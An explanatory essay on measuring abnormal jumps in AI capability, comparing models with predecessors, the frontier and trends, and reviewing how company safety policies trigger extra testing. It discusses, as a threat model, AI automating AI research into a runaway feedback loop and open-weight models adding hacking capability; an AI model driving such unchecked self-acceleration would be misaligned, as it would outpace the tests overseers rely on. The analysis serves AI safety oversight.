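# Defining an abnormal jump in AI capability: previous model, industry frontier or historical trend

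## What counts as a jump and how AI progress is measured

A jump in AI capability is a gain larger than past progress would lead an observer to expect. People identify jumps by comparing a new model with the developer's previous model, the best model that any company has released (the frontier), or the trend line extended from past progress. The choice of comparison matters because a model can score far above its predecessor and still be exactly on the trend line. It affects rules as well as forecasts, since some company safety policies and some proposals to restrict AI systems from improving themselves impose duties in response to unusually fast progress.

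### Why safety rules refer to pace

Most safety thresholds concern level, meaning what a model can do, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Pace is a separate worry, partly because testing takes time. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, needs at least one to two weeks to run its best-known evaluation on a single model, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to rely on a suite of automated research tasks to show that its models fell short of a danger threshold, reasoning that a model that failed the tasks could not speed up AI research much. By April 2026 its recent models were beating top human performers' scores, and Anthropic conceded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos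 Preview that the suite no longer supplied this evidence. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that measuring them was getting harder. If a developer's models improve as much in four months as they used to in ten, tests and safeguards planned around the old schedule will be late.

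Fast progress may also be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. AI companies use their models to do this research, so a better model may help its makers build the next one sooner, and the next one may help them even more. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, such automation could compress many years of progress into months. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a dramatic acceleration in the pace of progress, such as a doubling, caused by automated research. The company wants the threshold to trigger before the feedback loop becomes extreme.

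Outsiders can see only the total pace of progress, which more staff, better tools or more computing power will raise, as well as AI. Anthropic therefore uses the total pace to rule out acceleration by AI. If progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up, assuming that nothing else was slowing progress down at the same time. If progress has sped up, somebody must find out why, which can be difficult. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

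### How a capability index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. Single benchmarks measure the pace of progress poorly over several years because models' scores approach the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces this pattern on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and researchers can learn almost nothing from the last few points about how much the models improved.

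A capability index gets around this by linking benchmarks together. If several models take both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. A model that took only the old test can then be compared on the same scale with one that took only the new test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, set out the method. The research institute Epoch AI maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

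The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A big rise in a benchmark score can therefore reflect a steep slope as easily as a big improvement in the model.

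Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together, choosing the values that best fit the whole table of scores. The fit doesn't use release dates, computing power or company names, so any trend over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption.

Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 160 is not "7% more capable" than one that scores 150. Differences between scores are meaningful, and so are relative changes in slope. If a trend doubles from 7 points a year to 14, progress has sped up, although neither number means much alone. A model's score can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index, even if nobody has retested the model. A developer can also inflate a model's score by tuning it to do well on particular benchmarks.

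Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the frontier on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An uncertainty of about three points either side is typical of the best models of 2026, and three points is roughly two and a half months of progress at that rate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of statistical method that Epoch AI made partly to make such intervals more reliable.

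Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's ECI, called the AECI. It used Epoch AI's method and fitted it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Outsiders can repeat the method on public scores, but they cannot reproduce Anthropic's numbers. Because only a few models and tests connect the internal results to the public ones, 160 on the AECI is not equivalent to 160 on the ECI, and there is no reason to assume that a point is the same size on both. Ratios calculated within each index can be compared, such as the slope ratio, which is the pace after a chosen date divided by the pace before it. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. A different reasonable selection would favour or hide different strengths, and few existing benchmarks were hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview precisely.

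### Time horizons

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time the work takes a human. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

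To obtain the number, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times as each task's length. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the later version of the suite no usable human time existed, and METR used an expert's value. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

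log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's results. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(a/b). GPT-4 comes out at about 4 minutes.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and an AI usually finishes the ones it can do several times faster than a person. Success doesn't drop off sharply at the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

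Because horizons grow by doubling, pace on this scale is measured in doublings per year. When the ECI launched, five index points corresponded to roughly one doubling, so the straight line on the ECI chart and the steep exponential on METR's chart show much the same history of AI progress on different axes.

The time horizon has become a poor way to judge a single release, though. Lee reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and too few harder ones remained to show where it failed. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. The long-run trend is more reliable than the individual measurements, which are the basis for calling one new model a jump. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon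 trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Both scales also depend on assumptions about what counts as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so a tenfold gain from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ECI points are equal steps only if the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, describes every benchmark. A different curve would hardly change the ranking of models, but it would widen some gaps between them and shrink others. A bend in the trend can therefore come from the benchmarks rather than the models.

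### One release, three gaps

An invented example shows how much the comparisons can differ. A developer's last model, released four months ago, scored 150 on a capability index. That score was on the developer's own trend, which rises by 12 points a year. The best existing model from any company scores 156. The developer now releases a model that scores 160.

The new model is 10 points above its predecessor and 4 points above the frontier. The trend rises one point a month, so it predicted 154 for the release date, and the new model is 6 points above that. Dividing by the trend's speed turns the last gap into time:

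months ahead of trend = (score − trend value on the release date) / trend gain per month

Here the model is (160 − 154) / 1, or six, months ahead of the trend. The developer gained ten points in four months, which would have taken ten months at the trend rate. METR's trends are measured in doublings, so the lead is the number of doublings above trend multiplied by the doubling time. If the trend doubles every seven months, a model with twice the expected horizon is seven months ahead.

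The result is sensitive to the assumed trend because the slope enters the formula twice. A trend of 24 points a year, twice the assumed pace, would have predicted a score of 158, and the remaining 2 points would be worth one month, reducing the lead from six months to one. Measurement error also adds uncertainty. If the new score could be off by 3 points either way, as with the best models on the ECI, the lead could be anywhere from three to nine months, before allowing for error in the trend.

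### Level jumps and changes of pace

If the 6 points are real, they could reflect either a level jump or a change of pace. A level jump is a one-time gain after which progress continues at the old pace. It might happen because the developer found a single large improvement or trained a much bigger model than usual. A change of pace is a lasting change in the slope of the trend. The distinction is important for a rule concerned with AI speeding up its own development, because a feedback loop should keep producing fast gains, while a lucky discovery may not.

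A gain of ten points in four months is a rate of 30 points a year, two and a half times the old trend. But a straight line fits any two scores perfectly, so the new model's score cannot show whether the pace has changed. Scores from later models are needed to tell.

| Months after the new model | Score was a fluke, old trend holds | Level jump | Change of pace to 30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | 160 | 160 |
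| 4 | 158 | 164 | 170 |
| 8 | 162 | 168 | 180 |
| 12 | 166 | 172 | 190 |

After four months, a level jump and a change of pace are only 6 points apart, so error in the index could still make them hard to tell apart. After a year the gap is 18 points, and they are hard to confuse. Anthropic was still at the early stage in April 2026. Its trend had bent upward with Claude Mythos Preview, and the company wrote that it did not know whether this would continue.

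Real cases can also fail to fit neatly into one category. A developer may have a level jump and a milder change of pace together, which is how dprkay (2026) interpreted Anthropic's later scores in *dprkay's Shortform*. The pace may also rise gradually, with no date at which the old trend ended. Ho and colleagues' method looks for a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI says it still needs better ways to detect more continuous accelerations.

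## Comparison with the developer's previous model

The simplest test for a jump is to subtract the score of the developer's previous model from the score of the new one. An analyst can stop there, or go on to divide by the time between the two models:

gain = new score − previous score

rate of gain = (new score − previous score) / time between the models

In the invented example above, the gain was 10 points and the rate was 30 points a year. The gain measures how much safety staff have to adjust to at once, whether the developer spent two months or two years on the model. For a rule about AI speeding up AI research, the rate matters more because it measures how fast the developer is moving.

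A developer can make this comparison before anyone outside has seen the new model. It has both models, so it can give them the same tools, time limits and tasks, including confidential tasks that it would never give a rival's model. It doesn't have to choose a trend line or wait for other companies' scores. Subtracting one model's score from the other's also removes some errors in the test. For example, if a tenth of the answer key is wrong, both models lose roughly the same marks.

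Comparing a new model with the previous one assumes that testers try as hard with both. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that some of its evaluations up to October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. If testers add such a technique for the new model but reuse the old model's recorded score, part of the apparent gain comes from the technique. When both models score close to the maximum on a test, their scores understate the gain.

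### Triggers based on compute and on generations

Early safety policies measured the distance between models by their training inputs, usually as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency raises effective compute fourfold.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a rule of this kind from October 2024. Under that rule, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training (the further training and tooling that follow a model's main training run). The post-training interval had been three months, but Anthropic missed one deadline by three days and concluded that the short interval pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Google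 DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, called for tests at every twofold rise in effective compute.

How often such a rule requires a test depends on how fast effective compute is growing. In an example in Anthropic's current policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, two years' growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). The number of months between tests is 12 × ln(trigger) / ln(yearly growth), where the trigger is the growth factor that requires a new test.

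| Trigger | Months between tests at 9× a year | Months between tests at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4× (Anthropic, 2024) | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6× (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Tests triggered by compute therefore become more frequent when progress speeds up, even if nobody has noticed the acceleration. Anthropic's six-month clause would have applied before its compute clause at the slower growth rate, but at the faster rate the compute clause would have applied first, after less than four months.

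The weakness of these triggers is that nobody can reliably predict how much a given rise in effective compute will increase capability. Anthropic originally wanted its tests to warn of a dangerous capability while it was still a sixfold scale-up in effective compute away, so that a model could not reach it during the fourfold step between tests. It later conceded that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict such margins.

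All three companies have since replaced those documents. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced the numbers with regular testing and attention to any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July 8 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. The company must also publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model in internal use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those earlier models. The policy does not define "significantly" with a number, so the company has to judge each case.

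OpenAI has measured progress in whole model generations. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets a "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. One way to cross it is to make a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gave four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. This is a much higher bar than Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling.

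Requiring several months of such progress keeps one lucky release from triggering the rule, since three months contain about three generations at four weeks each. Anthropic similarly bases part of its threshold on the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. A generation is a loose unit, though, because companies decide when to give a model a new number. Naming o1 and o3 makes OpenAI's rule more definite, since anyone can score those two models on an index and convert the threshold into points.

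### How release timing changes the result

Suppose a rule requires extra safety work whenever a model gains 8 points or more over its predecessor, and the normal pace is 12 points a year. A developer progressing at twice that pace gains 12 points in six months, so the rule applies if it waits that long to release its next model. If it releases a model every two months, each one gains 4 points, and the developer can gain 24 points in a year without triggering the rule.

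Frequent small releases can be good commercial practice, and they have the same effect on the rule even if the developer isn't trying to avoid it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained about this pattern in Anthropic's assessments of biological risk, where each new model is moderately better than the last and the company decides whether the latest step crosses a threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz called the results as a whole a modest improvement and thought it unlikely that this step had crossed the threshold, but he worried that the method would not catch the step that does.

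Dividing the gain in score by the time between models adjusts for different release intervals, since 4 points in two months and 12 points in six months are both 24 points a year. But it also magnifies measurement error when the interval is short. If each score could be off by 3 points either way, and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores could be off by about 4.2 points. Over six months, the rate is then 24 points a year, give or take 8.5. Over two months, it is 24 give or take 25, which is compatible with no progress at all. Errors that both models share would cancel, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller than this, but a rate calculated over a few weeks is still close to worthless.

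A better remedy is to measure each new model against the last one that underwent a full assessment. In the example, the second small release would then stand 8 points above the reference and trigger the rule. Anthropic's fourfold-compute rule worked this way. Small releases can more easily avoid triggering its current policy, because an analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a release, also counts as a public analysis of a model's risks. A series of small releases, each with its own system card, can therefore raise the reference point a little at a time. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem, since Anthropic has to review the overall position at least every six months.

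Anthropic has also used a fixed reference point. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A developer cannot avoid this kind of commitment by making smaller improvements with each release. But eventually every new frontier model exceeds the reference model, and the rule no longer distinguishes a jump from routine progress.

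Long gaps between releases cause the reverse problem. A developer that releases nothing for 14 months, while progressing at the normal 12 points a year, will show a gain of 14 points and trigger the 8-point rule. This is the right result if the rule is meant to make sure that safeguards can cope with a much stronger model, but a false alarm if it is meant to detect acceleration. Dividing the gain by the time between releases removes the false alarm.

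Dividing the gain by the time between models requires the right dates, however, and outsiders usually know only the release dates. In the next example, a developer finishes a model every six months and gains 6 points each time, but delays the second model's release by four months for safety work.

| Model | Score | Finished | Released | Points a year, by finishing date | Points a year, by release date |
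|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | month 0 | month 0 | n/a | n/a |
| B | 156 | month 6 | month 10 | 12 | 7.2 |
| C | 162 | month 12 | month 12 | 12 | 36 |

The rate of progress stayed constant, but when measured by release dates it appears to slump and then accelerate fivefold. A rule based on release dates would flag model C because the developer had been careful with model B.

Even when the dates are exact, a high rate of improvement can have an ordinary explanation. A developer that has fallen behind may improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals already use, and comparing its new model only with its previous one would not show this.

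### Which model counts as the previous one

A developer with one line of models has an obvious predecessor for each release. Most large developers sell models of several sizes, and the choice of which earlier model to compare with a new release can determine whether the result is a gain or a loss.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited it to selected organisations. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described as a meaningful upgrade to the company's flagship. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on several key benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview. On the AECI chart that Anthropic published in April, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. The company's later figures imply roughly 156.5 for Opus 4.7, close to the company's old trend. Opus 4.7 therefore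 gained about 3.5 points over Opus 4.6 in ten weeks, or 18 points a year, but scored about 4.5 points below Mythos Preview, announced nine days earlier, which is a rate of about minus 180 points a year.

The second rate is absurd because it treats the difference between a large model and a smaller one as progress over time. Mythos Preview is still the natural reference for a safety team that wants to know whether new dangers have appeared, because it is the developer's strongest existing model, so the finding that Opus 4.7 falls below it is useful. A customer who wants to know what the same money buys this spring should compare Opus 4.7 with the previous Opus model.

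Mythos Preview is hard to compare with a previous model because it had no predecessor in its tier. Anthropic called its benchmark results a "striking leap". The model gained about 8 points over Opus 4.6 in two months, but that figure combines the research done in that time with any gain from moving to a higher tier.

When a developer alternates between model tiers, comparing each model with the one released just before it can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a large model scores 160 in January, a small one scores 155 in April and another large one scores 166 in July. The July model is 11 points above the April model after three months, a rate of 44 points a year. Compared with the January model, the last large one, it has gained 6 points in six months, or 12 a year.

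### Model 2

The previous model may also be one that the public has never used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed an internal system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic was using it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory model versions that it trains but does not intend to release.

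Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on internal tasks but wrote that Model 2 did not show a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 came between Mythos Preview and Model 2, and how it compares with Mythos Preview depends on the test. The Chinese news article *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (凤凰网, 2026) reported AECI scores that an online commentator had posted: 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gave results on CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose the causes of problems from Anthropic's own work that its staff have since solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

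| Comparison | AECI, points | CoBench, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 over Mythos Preview | +2.4 | −4.5 |
| Model 2 over Mythos 5 | +1.5 | +12.5 |
| Model 2 over Mythos Preview | +3.9 | +8.0 |

Model 2 improved less over its predecessor on the general index than that predecessor had over the model before it, but the reverse was true on CoBench, the test closest to AI research, where Model 2 improved much more and its predecessor had declined. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built it for internal work and did not give it the full range of general skills. If so, its CoBench score may partly reflect specialisation, and neither score cleanly measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving overall.

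CoBench also favours later models over Mythos Preview. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which removed many of that model's successes and kept its failures. A newer model with different strengths would score higher on the remaining problems even if it were no better overall. This makes the 8-point gain over Mythos Preview hard to interpret and Mythos 5's lower score more surprising.

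Anthropic's remark is somewhat reassuring, because another gain of 8 index points would have been strong evidence that the spring's leap was not a one-off. But a gain can be smaller than the largest recent one and still be abnormally fast. If Model 2 had gained 5 points in six weeks, the remark would still have been true, and the rate would have been about 43 points a year, roughly three times Anthropic's pace before Mythos Preview. A smaller gain also does not show that progress has returned to normal, because an exceptionally large gain is usually followed by a smaller one regardless of the trend.

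To judge the pace, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic finished each model. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 AECI points, Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, with about a month of progress. The pace was therefore ordinary if Model 2 came a month after Mythos 5, doubled if it came two weeks after, and slower if it came three months after. Even the 1.5-point lead is doubtful if the AECI is about as uncertain as the public index. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the April chart, read by eye, and 158.91 in the August figures. That difference is larger than Model 2's lead, so comparing a score from one set with a score from the other could show a false gain or hide a real one.

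Disclosing Model 2 also changed the comparison for later models. If the next public model scored 165 on the same scale, customers would see a gain of 3.7 points over Mythos 5, while Anthropic's staff would see a gain of 2.2 points over Model 2. Under the company's policy, the comparison is with Model 2, because it is now among the models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed.

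## Comparison with the industry frontier

The frontier on any date is the highest score that any developer's model has reached so far. It rises when a model sets a record and stays flat the rest of the time. A frontier jump is the amount by which a new model exceeds the frontier as it stood just before the release:

frontier jump = new score − highest earlier score from any developer

A model that sets no record has a frontier jump of zero, even if it improves greatly on its developer's previous model. Epoch AI's index provides a real series of scores, starting with GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025.

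| New record | Developer | Released | ECI | Frontier jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 |
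| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

The frontier rose 12.5 points in ten months, but no single model raised it by much more than the error in one score. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.75 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier, and less than a point higher than OpenAI's best model.

Outsiders can calculate a frontier jump from public scores without deciding which of a developer's models counts as the predecessor. However, the highest of many uncertain scores is usually a little too high, because the leader tends to be a model whose score was raised by measurement error. At the end of July 2026, the top four models on the index were within 1.5 points of each other, and each score was uncertain by about three points. A new model is compared with the highest of these scores, so its frontier jump will tend to understate the real advance.

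### The marginal-risk argument

People who measure new models against the frontier usually care about marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what already exists. They argue that anyone who wants to misuse AI can already use the best existing model and gains nothing new from a second model of equal ability, so only a model that exceeds the frontier adds danger.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, applies this reasoning to open weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model on their own computers. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". OpenAI made a similar comparison in August 2025, before the industry had models as good at hacking as today's. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes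 how OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The resulting model still did worse than o3, an existing closed model. This was reassuring mainly because o3 itself fell below the level of biological risk that OpenAI classes as high, since a model that trails a dangerous frontier may still be dangerous.

The safeguards that developers put on their best models weaken the first premise. In July 2026 the British and American government AI institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* noted that the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which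 stay on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get further with K3 than with a stronger model that refuses to help, depending on how easily he can get around the refusals. OpenAI went further in September with its Astra model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would be able to use the model's full power.

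Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, defends the premise on other grounds. He argues that attackers already have powerful tools, because open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones and anyone can strip out their safety training and tune them for attacks. He also thinks attackers will mostly avoid closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them. But if he is right, the reference for misuse should be the best open-weight model. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, 5.2 points below the frontier but 5.3 points above GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released a month earlier. For someone who can only use open weights, that 5.3-point gap is a bigger step than any in the table above.

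The second premise, that another model of equal ability adds nothing, ignores price, access and control. Once a model's weights have spread, its developer can hardly restrict who uses it, watch for abuse or update its safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that because a release is irreversible, developers must consider how ready the world is for a model as well as the model itself. When the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with outside partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open-weight models "at or near" the state of the art in hacking would probably speed up attacks. Brockman runs a competitor, and the same article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, but his warning directly contradicts the premise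 because it includes models that only come near the state of the art.

Time also matters, because society may take months to adapt to a capability. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one suite of long hacking tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and K3 now does too. Defenders therefore had only a few months between the first such model and one that anybody could download. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of critical software vulnerabilities revealed in October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. He took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. But a model that is no stronger than the frontier can add to their workload if it gives many more people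 the same ability. It can also help them, since defenders can use it to find and fix bugs.

Another gap in the argument is that a general index can hide a lead or a lag in a particular field. K3's general score was about four months behind the frontier. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, it scored 32%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. A different model could set a record in a dangerous field while its general score stayed below the frontier. A company claiming that its model adds no danger therefore has to compare it with the frontier separately for each danger.

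### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the new model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's in-house hacking test, compared with 33.3% for K3. In this test, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model receives the source code and compiled version of a program such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

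K3.1 Pro scored 81% on the hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor 14 weeks earlier. It is unclear how much general progress this represents, because the test's slope (how steeply scores rise with capability) is unknown. Under the equation behind the ECI, the same rise takes about 10 index points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 27 on one as shallow as WeirdML. Much of the gain was probably specific to hacking, since the score on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects rose only from 56% to 61%.

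Moonshot found that hacking ability had risen steadily as it scaled up post-training, and traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the release. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. The cuts dropped K3.1 Pro below V4.1-Flash, so the released version set no record on this test, even among open-weight models. Moonshot adds that the released version trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this because the test is internal.

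The gain does not count on the frontier measure, but it was not harmless. Anyone with enough computing power can now aim to run, copy and retrain a model that solves four-fifths of a set of real exploit tasks, and nobody can recall it. The 81% may also understate the risk of the release. OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss to be dangerous before testing it, because an attacker could do the same. The 90.5% is a rough guide to what someone might restore by putting the security tasks back into training, though only well-funded groups could afford to retrain a model with about three trillion parameters. In the release's favour, Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, and DeepSeek's model was already available to attackers.

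A frontier jump of zero is also no evidence against self-improvement at Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 6.3 points more on the ECI than K2.6 had three months earlier, a rate of about 27 points a year, nearly twice the frontier's. Ordinary catching up could explain this, especially if Moonshot trained K3 on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why K3 did so much better in general than on exploits. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to more reinforcement learning, but Maier notes that the company released too little information on data and compute for anyone to be more specific.

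A feedback loop could still start at a company that is behind. Suppose a developer is 12 points below the frontier when its models begin to speed up its research, so that it gains 28 points a year while the frontier gains 14. It would need about ten months to catch up, and until then its frontier jump would be zero, although its pace may have doubled.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some company policies make safeguards depend on what rivals have done. Anthropic's policy has an appendix with three commitments about competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

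| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
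| A competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race where one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic deliberately left this case out. It used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but it now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic says in the policy that it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

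The policy also allows Anthropic to argue that its models add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does so when risk is high across the industry, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

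OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

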